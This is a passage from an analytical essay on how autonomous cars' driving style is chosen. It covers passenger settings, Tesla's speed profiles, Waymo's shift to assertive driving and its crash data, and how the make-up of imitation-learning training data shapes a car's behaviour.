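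Contissa and colleagues also doubt that the alternatives would work well. If the state made impartial cars compulsory, many people might refuse to use them. If manufacturers fixed the setting, they would compete for customers by protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

Real emergencies involve probabilities, so the researchers also describe a continuous version of the dial. Let x be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on the other person's. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability P, and carrying on would kill the other person with probability T. The car swerves if

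x × P < (1 − x) × T.

At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the other person's. If P is 50% and T is 90%, the weighted risk is 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the other person, so the car swerves. If T falls to 70%, the other person's weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car carries on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

The table shows how selfish the higher settings are. It gives the risk to the passenger above which the car would carry on even if doing so were certain to kill a pedestrian.

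| Weight on passenger's life (x) | Passenger's life relative to pedestrian's | Car kills the pedestrian if swerving carries a risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the choices a car would make with the dial at 0.95 would be legally acceptable. They think legislators or courts should set a maximum, and that a manufacturer whose dial goes above it should share the liability. They also think selfish settings should at least cost more to insure.

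The knob lets a passenger weigh one life against another. A passenger who wants a faster ride is weighing a few minutes against other people's safety, and saving time is not grounds for a necessity defence. The legal argument for the knob therefore gives little support to letting passengers choose a driving style, which is the choice companies actually offer.

### The prisoner's dilemma reply

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied to proposals for personal settings, arguing that such settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off when all do so. They compared personal settings with a mandatory one that minimises harm.

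Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example in which three people travel in two cars. The expected number of deaths in a dilemma is 1 if a mandatory setting makes cars minimise harm, and 1.5 if passengers choose selfish settings. These totals follow if one car holds two people and the other holds one, the occupants of one car must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides. Cars that minimise harm always save the pair, whereas selfish cars save their own occupants, so two people die half the time.

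The same assumptions determine the risk to any one person. That person is equally likely to be any of the three, and their car always uses the setting they chose.

| Your setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Switching to the selfish setting lowers your risk of death by 1/6, whatever the others do. But if everyone switches, each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should require all cars to minimise harm, because this is in everyone's interest.

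The strength of this reply depends on how selfish people would be. Krügel and Uhl found that participants in their German survey were willing to accept some risk for others' benefit, and they suggest that the conflict may be milder for small everyday risks than for certain death. In Gogoll and Müller's game, a player could be in either car. But a pedestrian who doesn't own a car has no setting to change and never benefits from a selfish one, so other people's selfish settings only add danger. The objection to selfish settings is therefore stronger than it appears in the game.

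In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Bracanović argues that personal settings would use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory setting would do the same on behalf of the state while taking a moral decision away from the individual. Bracanović would give cars no rules for choosing between lives. Cars can do without a setting in emergencies, which are rare, but not in ordinary traffic, where every car has to keep some distance from the vehicle ahead and leave some room when passing cyclists.

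### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla has gone furthest in selling a choice of driving styles. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can do most of the driving, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and be ready to intervene. An early version offered three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla told drivers that in Assertive the car would follow other vehicles more closely, change lanes more often and might make "rolling stops", passing a stop sign without fully stopping.

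In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove the rolling stop, a feature that let them pass through all-way stops without fully stopping. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph on a road with a low speed limit, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, though many human drivers do it at empty junctions and some would call it sensible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, treated the feature as a safety defect even though each driver had chosen it and was supposed to be supervising.

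By October 2025, Tesla had five speed profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla said in its release notes that Sloth would drive more slowly than Chill and choose lanes more conservatively, and that Mad Max would drive faster than Hurry and change lanes more often. Drivers can learn from these descriptions which profile is faster, but not how much risk each adds. Tesla also reposted a social media message that recommended Mad Max to people who were running late.

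Some drivers reported that Mad Max exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. Shepardson reported in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that the agency also said the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car using FSD ran a red light and then crashed. The reports concern FSD in general, so they are not evidence about Mad Max.

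NHTSA's positions in 2022 and 2025 are compatible, because a driver can be responsible for a violation while the manufacturer is responsible for a defect that makes it more likely. But it is still unclear why a setting that rolls past a stop sign at 5 mph is a defect if one that speeds is the driver's responsibility. One possible reason is that Tesla designed and described the rolling stop as a way of not stopping, whereas a driver can notice and correct speeding, though only if they know the speed limit.

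### The Belgian tests

In July 2026, the Belgian road safety group johanna.be tested FSD over three days and about 400 km, mainly in places meant to be safe for walking and cycling. According to the group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h when it did. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on "cycle streets", where Belgian law forbids this.

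At 30 km/h, with a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 10 m. At 44 km/h, it needs nearly 19 m. If a child steps out 10 m ahead, the slower car just stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 37 km/h. Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves the passenger 38 seconds per kilometre. johanna.be cites World Health Organization figures showing that a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision is almost six times higher at 44 km/h than at 30.

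The car's screen made supervision harder. Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that it displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. The car often recognised the sign but still displayed a limit of 50 km/h. A driver who relied on the display would have thought the car was well within the legal limit.

The Flemish transport ministry nevertheless maintained that the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). It also described FSD as a learning system with considerable potential to prevent accidents. The Dutch vehicle authority, which had approved FSD in April, said it would consider the report. Earlier in September, Tesla had published its own study, which found that cars using FSD did not speed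 excessively and matched the traffic around them.

Three days of testing by a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists cannot establish how FSD drives across Europe, and the speeding looks more like an error than a style anybody chose. Still, the test weakens the argument that a supervising driver's choice makes the car's behaviour acceptable, because people can't take responsibility for breaking a speed limit if the car gives them the wrong limit.

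johanna.be also found that the car was generally careful and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. The same car was therefore cautious about yielding and incautious about speed. A single scale from Sloth to Mad Max may be too simple for a passenger who wants a brisk ride on the motorway and a patient one near a school.

### School zones without a driver

Nobody supervises the driving in a robotaxi. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) describes the taxis as driverless. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes or injuries.

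Opening a review does not mean the agency accepts the claim, and three videos are weak evidence. The difficulty is plausible, though, because a school-zone limit may apply for only part of the day. In a 100-day test on public roads described by the University of Queensland (2026), supervised FSD struggled with such time-restricted limits, among other things.

If the allegation is true, NHTSA's answer about Mad Max does not apply, because the person in the back seat has no duty to watch the speed and may be looking at a phone. Passengers in an ordinary taxi can ask the driver to hurry, but the driver can refuse and would get any speeding ticket. A robotaxi company that let passengers choose a faster driving style would have to program the car to refuse some requests, and would be responsible for the result.

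### Consent

Passengers' autonomy is a good reason to let them take risks with their own safety, but driving style also affects people outside the car, who have not agreed to the passenger's choice. In the Belgian example, the passenger gains 38 seconds, while the child who steps into the road gains nothing and bears most of the danger. In Bracanović's example, a customer can reasonably presume that a courier agrees to deliver a pizza, but not that he agrees to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid hitting a truck.

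Defenders of passenger choice can reply that human drivers already impose risks on others without their consent. A pedestrian, for example, never agreed to the habits of the impatient driver next door. If society tolerates a range of driving styles in humans, it seems inconsistent to demand that every automated car drive the same way.

This reply works fairly well between drivers, because all of them have and benefit from the same freedom to be assertive. It works less well for children and for adults who do not drive. It also leaves out how a profile changes the choice. An impatient human driver decides on each close pass separately, and may hold back after seeing that the cyclist is a ten-year-old. Someone who selects a fast profile decides once, before seeing any of the people it will affect, and a company that adds the profile to its menu offers that decision to every customer.

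Even the passenger's own consent requires accurate information. In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's claims that FSD is several times safer than human driving (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They argue that Tesla compared crashes severe enough to set off its own cars' airbags with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which includes many milder ones. They also say Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the senators are right, a customer who relied on these figures would have underestimated the risk even before choosing a profile.

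### Choice within limits

A compromise between a single compulsory driving style and free choice is a menu limited to legal and safe settings. The ethical goal functions proposed by Reed and colleagues would leave this choice to manufacturers, not owners. The knob proposed by Contissa and colleagues would instead let passengers choose, but the law could limit how selfish a setting they chose.

Engineers can build such a menu. In the MAVERIC system, a neural network learns the following distance a person likes, but a separate controller keeps the car at that distance and can reject one that is too short. Under the Mobileye formula, a car travelling at 20 m/s might have a fixed minimum gap of 22 m, and its passenger could choose any gap from there up to 40 m. Choosing 40 m instead of 22 m would make the car arrive less than a second later, apart from any delay caused by other drivers pulling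 into the gap.

Legal limits would rule out some passengers' preferences. Participants in the MAVERIC study were told that the speed limit was 55 mph, yet average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the study's scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. A car that copied the fastest drivers would break the law for most of the trip. Restricting the choice of driving styles to legal ones would disappoint some customers, and anyone who defends passenger choice on the grounds of acceptance has to take that into account.

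The limits would also need to prevent excessive caution. A passenger who chooses to travel very slowly on a fast road may endanger the driver behind, and one who makes the car wait indefinitely behind a stopped truck holds up other traffic. Passengers could have almost complete control over other settings, such as how gently the car pulls away from an empty junction or whether it takes a slower route with fewer bends.

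The hardest settings to offer passengers are those that save them time by reducing someone else's margin of safety. If the minimum distance for passing a cyclist is 1.5 m, a passenger can choose 2 m without making the cyclist worse off. But a 1 m minimum would let the passenger choose to pass half a metre closer to avoid waiting, and the passenger is poorly placed to judge whether that is fair to the cyclist. Someone else has to set the minimum, whether based on crash data, a principle of fairness or the law.

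## Whether more assertive driving makes traffic safer

More assertive driving may sometimes be both faster and safer, because a hesitant car can get hit from behind or provoke other drivers into risky overtaking. The four views differ on who should trade safety against time, but they all depend on there being a conflict between the two. If there were no such conflict in most ordinary driving, a passenger in a hurry and a nervous pedestrian would want the same software, and there would be much less disagreement to resolve.

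### How each style can cause a crash

A timid car is most obviously dangerous when it stops while the driver behind expects it to go. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) describes a car that suddenly brakes at a traffic signal with an impatient driver close behind, and another that waits too long to turn left, which can enrage the people queuing behind it. Some researchers call drivers who block others "passive-aggressive" because they lead others to drive aggressively. Long gaps can also cause trouble. According to *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026), field recordings show aggressive drivers speeding up to fill the gaps that conservative drivers leave, and the cautious car may then have to brake to open a new one.

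An assertive car leaves less room for mistakes, including other people's. Suppose a car at a crosswalk sets off as soon as a pedestrian has cleared its bumper. If she turns back for a dropped phone, the car could hit her, whereas one that waited two more seconds would not have moved yet. Assertive cars can also make other people wait more. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis no longer hesitate, some will stay on the kerb until the road is empty. Crashes might then fall because pedestrians had become more afraid, and that reduction should not count as an improvement in the software.

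Both effects are probably real, so whether more assertive driving improves safety depends on how cautiously the car already drives. It may help a car that freezes at every junction, but may not help one that already drives briskly.

### Waymo's change of style

The best-known attempt to make a cautious fleet more assertive is Waymo's. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that for years Waymo's cars were the most polite on the road in San Francisco. If a Waymo reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it let the other car go first. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* reports complaints that the cars sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitated too long when merging. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, told the Journal that she used to avoid taking a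 Waymo downtown, and that one had once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

In December 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was "really necessary" for expanding the service in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. These reasons concern growth and traffic flow, and they don't show whether the new style is safer.

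People had noticed the change by then. One driver saw two Waymos switch lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Another resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop. Police in San Bruno had pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Jeffries was happier with the cars and now takes them downtown, although she sometimes thinks, "Ooh that was really close."

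Waymo said its cars are designed to come to a full stop. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said the software is designed to follow the rules of the road and that these rules sometimes conflict, as when a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line.

These are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and people who have heard that a car has become aggressive will look for signs of it. They also seem to mix design choices with faults. Moving off right behind a pedestrian plausibly results from a policy designed to reduce waiting, but failing to signal saves no time, so it looks more like a fault.

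### School buses, closed lanes and a police roadblock

Later incidents are harder to classify. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In early November 2026, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

On 6 November, another Waymo encountered a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic so that someone can clear debris from the road. Potter describes a video of it in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer then swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other traffic.

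California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones with workers in them. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to keep them out of such zones. The ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

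Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The California ban was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis again, over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

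Most of this looks like a failure to understand the scene. In the braking formula, such a failure gives the car the wrong probability of danger, while a change of style alters how it weighs one kind of error against the other. A car that does not realise a lane is closed may drive into it in any style. Hogan takes roughly this view in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Visiting drivers would know of no written rule for a traffic break, but people see a police car weaving with its lights on and stay behind it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) likewise attributes Waymo's troubles to situations for which its cars have no script. Work zones seem to be difficult for automated cars in general. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, which used reports on 2,100 automated cars and 35,133 human-driven ones, found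 that work zones featured more often in the automated cars' accidents, though about half of those cars had only driver assistance.

Still, an assertive style can make a misunderstanding more dangerous. Waymo had designed its cars to go around stopped delivery trucks. Such a car may try to go around any stopped vehicle, including a line of cars behind a police roadblock or a school bus with children getting off. A more passive car might have misread the same scene but waited. Caution therefore gives some protection in situations the designers did not foresee, while an assertive policy depends more on the car correctly identifying why the vehicle in front has stopped.

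Waymo could check this by replaying the sensor recordings in simulation with its older, more patient planner. If the older planner also drives into the closed lanes, the fault was probably in how the system interpreted the scene. If it waits, the more assertive driving style contributed.

### Waymo's crash record

Individual incidents cannot show whether a driving style is safer overall. The largest body of evidence on that question is Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. It had about 183 injury crashes instead of the expected 1,024, or 82% fewer. It also had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

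Waymo builds the benchmark in several steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for human drivers in the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that people fail to report 32% of them to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

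Without the third step, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The fourth step matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found a much lower human crash rate in San Francisco, 1.27 per million miles. That rate covers the whole urban area and is not adjusted for busy districts or unreported crashes. For the study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco, their figures put Waymo's injury-crash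 rate 76% below the human one, compared with 90% in Waymo's own analysis.

Two quite different methods therefore indicate that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on city streets. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and it does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark excludes freeways, so it does not cover the freeway incidents. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its own car, so the data omit some of the main ways in which either style might hurt people. For example, a hesitant Waymo might make two other drivers collide, or a pushy one might force a cyclist into a parked van.

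### Why the average cannot isolate the style

Waymo pools the miles from every software version since its driverless service began, explaining that smaller portions would make differences harder to detect. The 82% therefore combines years of polite driving with a shorter period of assertive driving, and Waymo also improved its sensors and prediction and entered new cities during that time.

Waymo also published its totals through December 2025, so earlier and later driving can be roughly separated. Subtracting those totals from the June 2026 totals leaves about 100 million miles, driven mostly in the first half of 2026, after Ludwick described the new style. The numbers below are approximate.

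| Injury crashes | Waymo, through 2025 | Human benchmark, through 2025 | Waymo, Jan–June 2026 | Human benchmark, Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 122 | 666 | 61 | 358 |
| Rear-end | 57 | 102 | 31 | 67 |
| At intersections | 10 | 262 | 5 | 142 |
| Side-to-side contact | 10 | 44 | 2 | 24 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 66 | 2 | 27 |
| Cyclist | 7 | 46 | 2 | 19 |
| Following an earlier collision | 11 | 35 | 12 | 20 |

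The overall reduction was 82% in the first period and 83% in the second. If assertive lane changes or quick starts at crosswalks had caused many more injuries, the increase should have appeared in the rows for side-to-side contact and pedestrians, and it did not. The comparison with human drivers got worse for crashes that followed an earlier collision, but the numbers are small, and one row in seven could easily look worse by chance.

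This is mild evidence against the fear that the new style made Waymo's cars much more dangerous, but hardly evidence that it made them safer. The change began no later than September 2025, so the earlier columns include some assertive driving. The later columns include Atlanta, which the earlier total left out. The crash counts for individual cities are also small. In San Francisco, where Waymo said it most needed assertiveness, the subtraction gives about 14 injury crashes in 29 million miles, or 0.48 per million, compared with 0.77 before. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Improvements in the cars' perception could also have hidden some harm from the new style.

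A rise in the raw crash rate does not necessarily mean that driving has become less safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only crash data* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles when the fleet had driven only 7.1 million. The rate is now 0.67, but the human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, as the service grew and the method changed.

Counts of minor crashes from before and after the new driving style are hard to compare, because the federal reporting rule changed on 16 June 2025, only months before people began to remark on the style. Companies no longer have to report the slightest contacts, so the number of reported minor crashes would have fallen even if the driving had stayed the same. Waymo (2025) had to account for this change in its own data. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS,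 2026) that current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Rear-end crashes

If timid automated cars are dangerous because they surprise the driver behind, rear-end crashes should make up a larger share of their crashes than of conventional cars' crashes. At first sight, the data appear to support this. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, an early study, found that 62% of automated cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, usually with another vehicle hitting the automated car, compared with about 30% for conventional vehicles. In Waymo's recent record, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark.

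However, a high share does not imply a high rate. If a car avoids almost every other kind of crash, the kind that other drivers cause will make up most of the crashes that remain. This is the California study's interpretation of its 62%. Per mile, Waymo has 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that figure rests on 13 crashes, and the uncertainty runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. There is therefore no sign that Waymo's cautious cars were hit from behind more often than human drivers are, although the reduction was smaller than for most other types of crash. The data end in 2024, so they mainly cover the period when Waymo's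 cars drove politely.

The details of Waymo's earliest crashes also weaken the case against caution. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 14 real and two simulated rear-end collisions, and in all but one of the 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was gradually slowing for a traffic control or traffic ahead, where a more assertive car would also have had to stop.

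Even if assertiveness does reduce these crashes, the gain has to be weighed against any harm to people in front of the car. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes through June 2026, so halving them would have prevented 44. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93. If more assertive driving had closed half of that gap, it would have added about 43 pedestrian crashes. The total number of injury crashes would have barely changed, but the added pedestrian crashes would probably have been more severe than the rear-end crashes prevented. Rear-end collisions account for only about 5% of deaths in crashes involving human drivers, according to Waymo's 2020 paper.

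There may also be other ways to avoid surprising the driver behind. A car can brake earlier and more gently without accepting smaller gaps. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) suggests teaching other drivers how automated cars behave and encouraging them to pay more attention around these cars.

### Experiments that vary assertiveness

In a simulator, researchers can change a car's driving style while holding everything else constant. In the clearest example, the *CounterPlay* study by Wei and colleagues found a trade-off between safety and progress, with the cautious setting leading to fewer collisions but also fewer completed trips.

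*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017) covers cars approaching pedestrians at crossings without signals. According to the paper, a more aggressive car should get through sooner but may crash more often. The paper therefore proposes setting limits on crossing time and crash rate, and accepting any level of aggressiveness that meets both.

Other simulations support the claim that cautious cars slow everyone down. *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (2024) simulated automated cars on a busy motorway on-ramp and found that those with very low assertiveness took longer than more assertive ones. The difference shrank considerably when the cautious cars cooperated, so some of the delay attributed to caution may come from each car deciding alone.

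*Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (2023) simulated traffic in which 60% of vehicles were automated and the rest had human drivers. When the researchers replaced half of the normal human drivers with conservative ones, the share of vehicles moving at less than about 5 mph rose from 22% to 67%. Replacing them with aggressive drivers instead also increased the share of slow vehicles, even though the aggressive drivers tried to drive faster. A mixture of styles may slow traffic more than any single style, which would be a reason for automated cars to behave as others expect.

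Less delay does not mean fewer injuries, however, and none of these studies shows that assertive automated cars crash less. Simulations are also poorly suited to testing the strongest argument for assertiveness, which is that timid cars create danger by angering or surprising people. A simulated driver gets angry only if a researcher has programmed it to. Studies of aggressive human drivers may not apply to automated cars either, because human aggression usually comes with other bad habits, whereas a robotaxi can accept a small gap while watching every vehicle around it. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), for example, treats aggressive and inattentive drivers as one group.

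### A test that could settle it

Nobody appears to have published a road test that changes only a driverless fleet's assertiveness. Waymo could run one, since its Safety Board can already release software to part of the fleet first. It would randomly assign cars operating in the same districts and at the same hours to two software versions that differed only in assertiveness. Improvements in perception or expansion to a new city would then affect both groups equally.

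A test that counted only injury crashes would take too long. At about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, each version would need to drive roughly 700 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. At Waymo's early 2026 pace, that would take about seven years, and Waymo would have replaced both versions long before then.

Near misses are much more common. If one occurred every 1,000 miles, each version would need less than half a million miles to reveal the same difference, and the fleet drives that far in about a day. Researchers usually measure near misses by either time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, or post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

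*Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* warns that researchers have not agreed on how short these times must be to count as a conflict, and that the ratio of conflicts to crashes is not fixed. An assertive car that waits one second less after a pedestrian passes will produce more short intervals by design, even if it reacts so quickly that it never hits anyone. Waymo would therefore have to check how often near misses turned into contact separately for each version.

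The trial should also record harm missing from the present data, such as collisions between other vehicles just after a Waymo has stopped or pushed in, and pedestrians who step back onto the kerb. Outside researchers would need the results for each software version, based on definitions fixed in advance. If the assertive version had fewer conflicts with the traffic behind and no more with pedestrians, even a campaigner for pedestrians would have little reason to oppose it. If conflicts with the traffic behind fell but those with pedestrians rose, the trial would show that there is a trade-off and how large it is.

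## How the make-up of training data sets a car's driving style

A developer might hope to avoid choosing a risk tolerance by training the car to copy human drivers, whose driving society already tolerates. The car would then follow at the distance people keep and yield when they yield. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in a passage that Greenspun (2023) quotes, compares the training of Tesla's software to the way people learn to speak or play chess, mainly by watching others.

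Human drivers differ in how closely they follow and how long they wait, so a developer who wants a car to drive as people do still has to decide which drivers it should copy and what it should do where those drivers behave differently.

### What imitation learning copies

Imitation learning starts with recordings that pair what a driver could see with what the driver did next. Training then adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as small as possible over all the recorded moments:

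average of loss(policy's action, driver's action).

The loss is a number that grows as the two actions move apart. When drivers disagree, the result depends on which loss the developer picks. Suppose that 70% of drivers on a motorway stay 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and 30% stay 1 second behind, in otherwise identical conditions. With a squared-error loss, the best single gap x minimises

0.7(x − 2)² + 0.3(x − 1)².

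A policy trained to minimise squared error learns to keep a gap of 1.7 seconds, the average of the recorded gaps, although no driver kept that distance. If it is trained to minimise absolute error instead, it learns the median gap, 2 seconds, and the close followers have no influence. A policy can also learn the full distribution of gaps and pick from it at random, so that it tailgates 30% of the time.

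Filtering or reweighting the recordings changes all three results.

| Recordings used | Gap with squared error | Gap with absolute error | Share of time at 1 second if the policy copies the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.7 s | 2 s | 30% |
| Everyone, with 2-second drivers counted three times | 1.9 s | 2 s | 13% |
| Everyone, with 1-second drivers counted three times | 1.4 s | 1 s | 56% |
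| Only gaps above 1.5 seconds | 2 s | 2 s | 0% |
| Only gaps below 1.5 seconds | 1 s | 1 s | 100% |

The developer could truthfully say of every row that the car learned from real drivers.

Averaging different drivers' paths can produce a path worse than any of them. If half the drivers steer left around a fallen branch and half steer right, the average path hits the branch. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the paths that 16 different "drivers", nearly all of them software, took through the same scenes. Among scenes with enough paths to compare, the drivers split into two distinct groups by sideways position in about 7% and by speed pattern in about 14%. To avoid averaging such different paths, many modern planners generate several possible paths and choose one, which requires a rule for choosing.

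Inverse reinforcement learning infers what drivers want, instead of copying what they do, by searching for a reward that would explain the recorded driving. It has a similar weakness, as Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) observe in *HAD-Gen*, because it tends to produce an average driver. They avoided this by sorting the recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups and learning a separate reward for each, so their results depend on how they defined the groups.

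### Three hours of careful autopilot

Kieto (2026) documents these choices in unusual detail in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. Kieto trained a small policy on 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving, from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The simulator's autopilot did the driving, with a target speed of 18 mph and lane changes switched off, so the policy could not learn to overtake from these recordings.

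To balance left turns, right turns and straight driving in Kieto's data, a program planned the routes, checked which manoeuvre the autopilot had made, and kept a recording only if the quota for that manoeuvre was not yet full. The data was still 89% straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn is mostly driving before and after the turn. Another filter discarded moments when the steering direction was mixed, which removed the beginnings of some turns. The autopilot was braking in only 2% of the training samples, so a policy that never braked would match the autopilot's braking 98% of the time.

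For errors of ordinary size, Kieto's loss formula also gives a steering error twice the weight of an equal braking error. There may be good engineering reasons for this choice, but someone who cared most about stopping for pedestrians might have reversed the weights.

The policy drove for hours on familiar and unfamiliar routes without a collision, but it was alone on the road, so the test does not show how it would treat other road users. Kieto presents the result as an observation, not a measurement. An earlier version, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, could follow a road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. Kieto concluded that failures cluster where there is little training data.

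When a car trained to copy an expert makes a small mistake, it can end up in a situation the expert never encountered, where it is more likely to make another. More recordings only partly fix this. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and a policy that acts 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute. Developers therefore often add training by trial and error, which requires a reward. To define that reward, they have to choose how much risk to accept, a choice that imitation was supposed to avoid.

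### Tesla's five-star drivers

Companies rarely explain how they select the human driving they use for training, but the Musk biography gives some detail about Tesla. According to the passage in *Cars that learn from humans*, Tesla's new planner had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, denied that learning from people would make the planner only as good as the average driver, because Tesla used human data only when people "handled a situation well". Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

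This is a sensible way to exclude terrible driving, but it adopts a passenger's standard, because Uber passengers award the stars. They notice hard braking and late arrivals, while a cyclist who gets too little room can't rate the trip. Many passengers would mark a driver down for frightening a cyclist, so the two standards overlap, but passengers and cyclists could disagree about how long a car should wait behind a bike.

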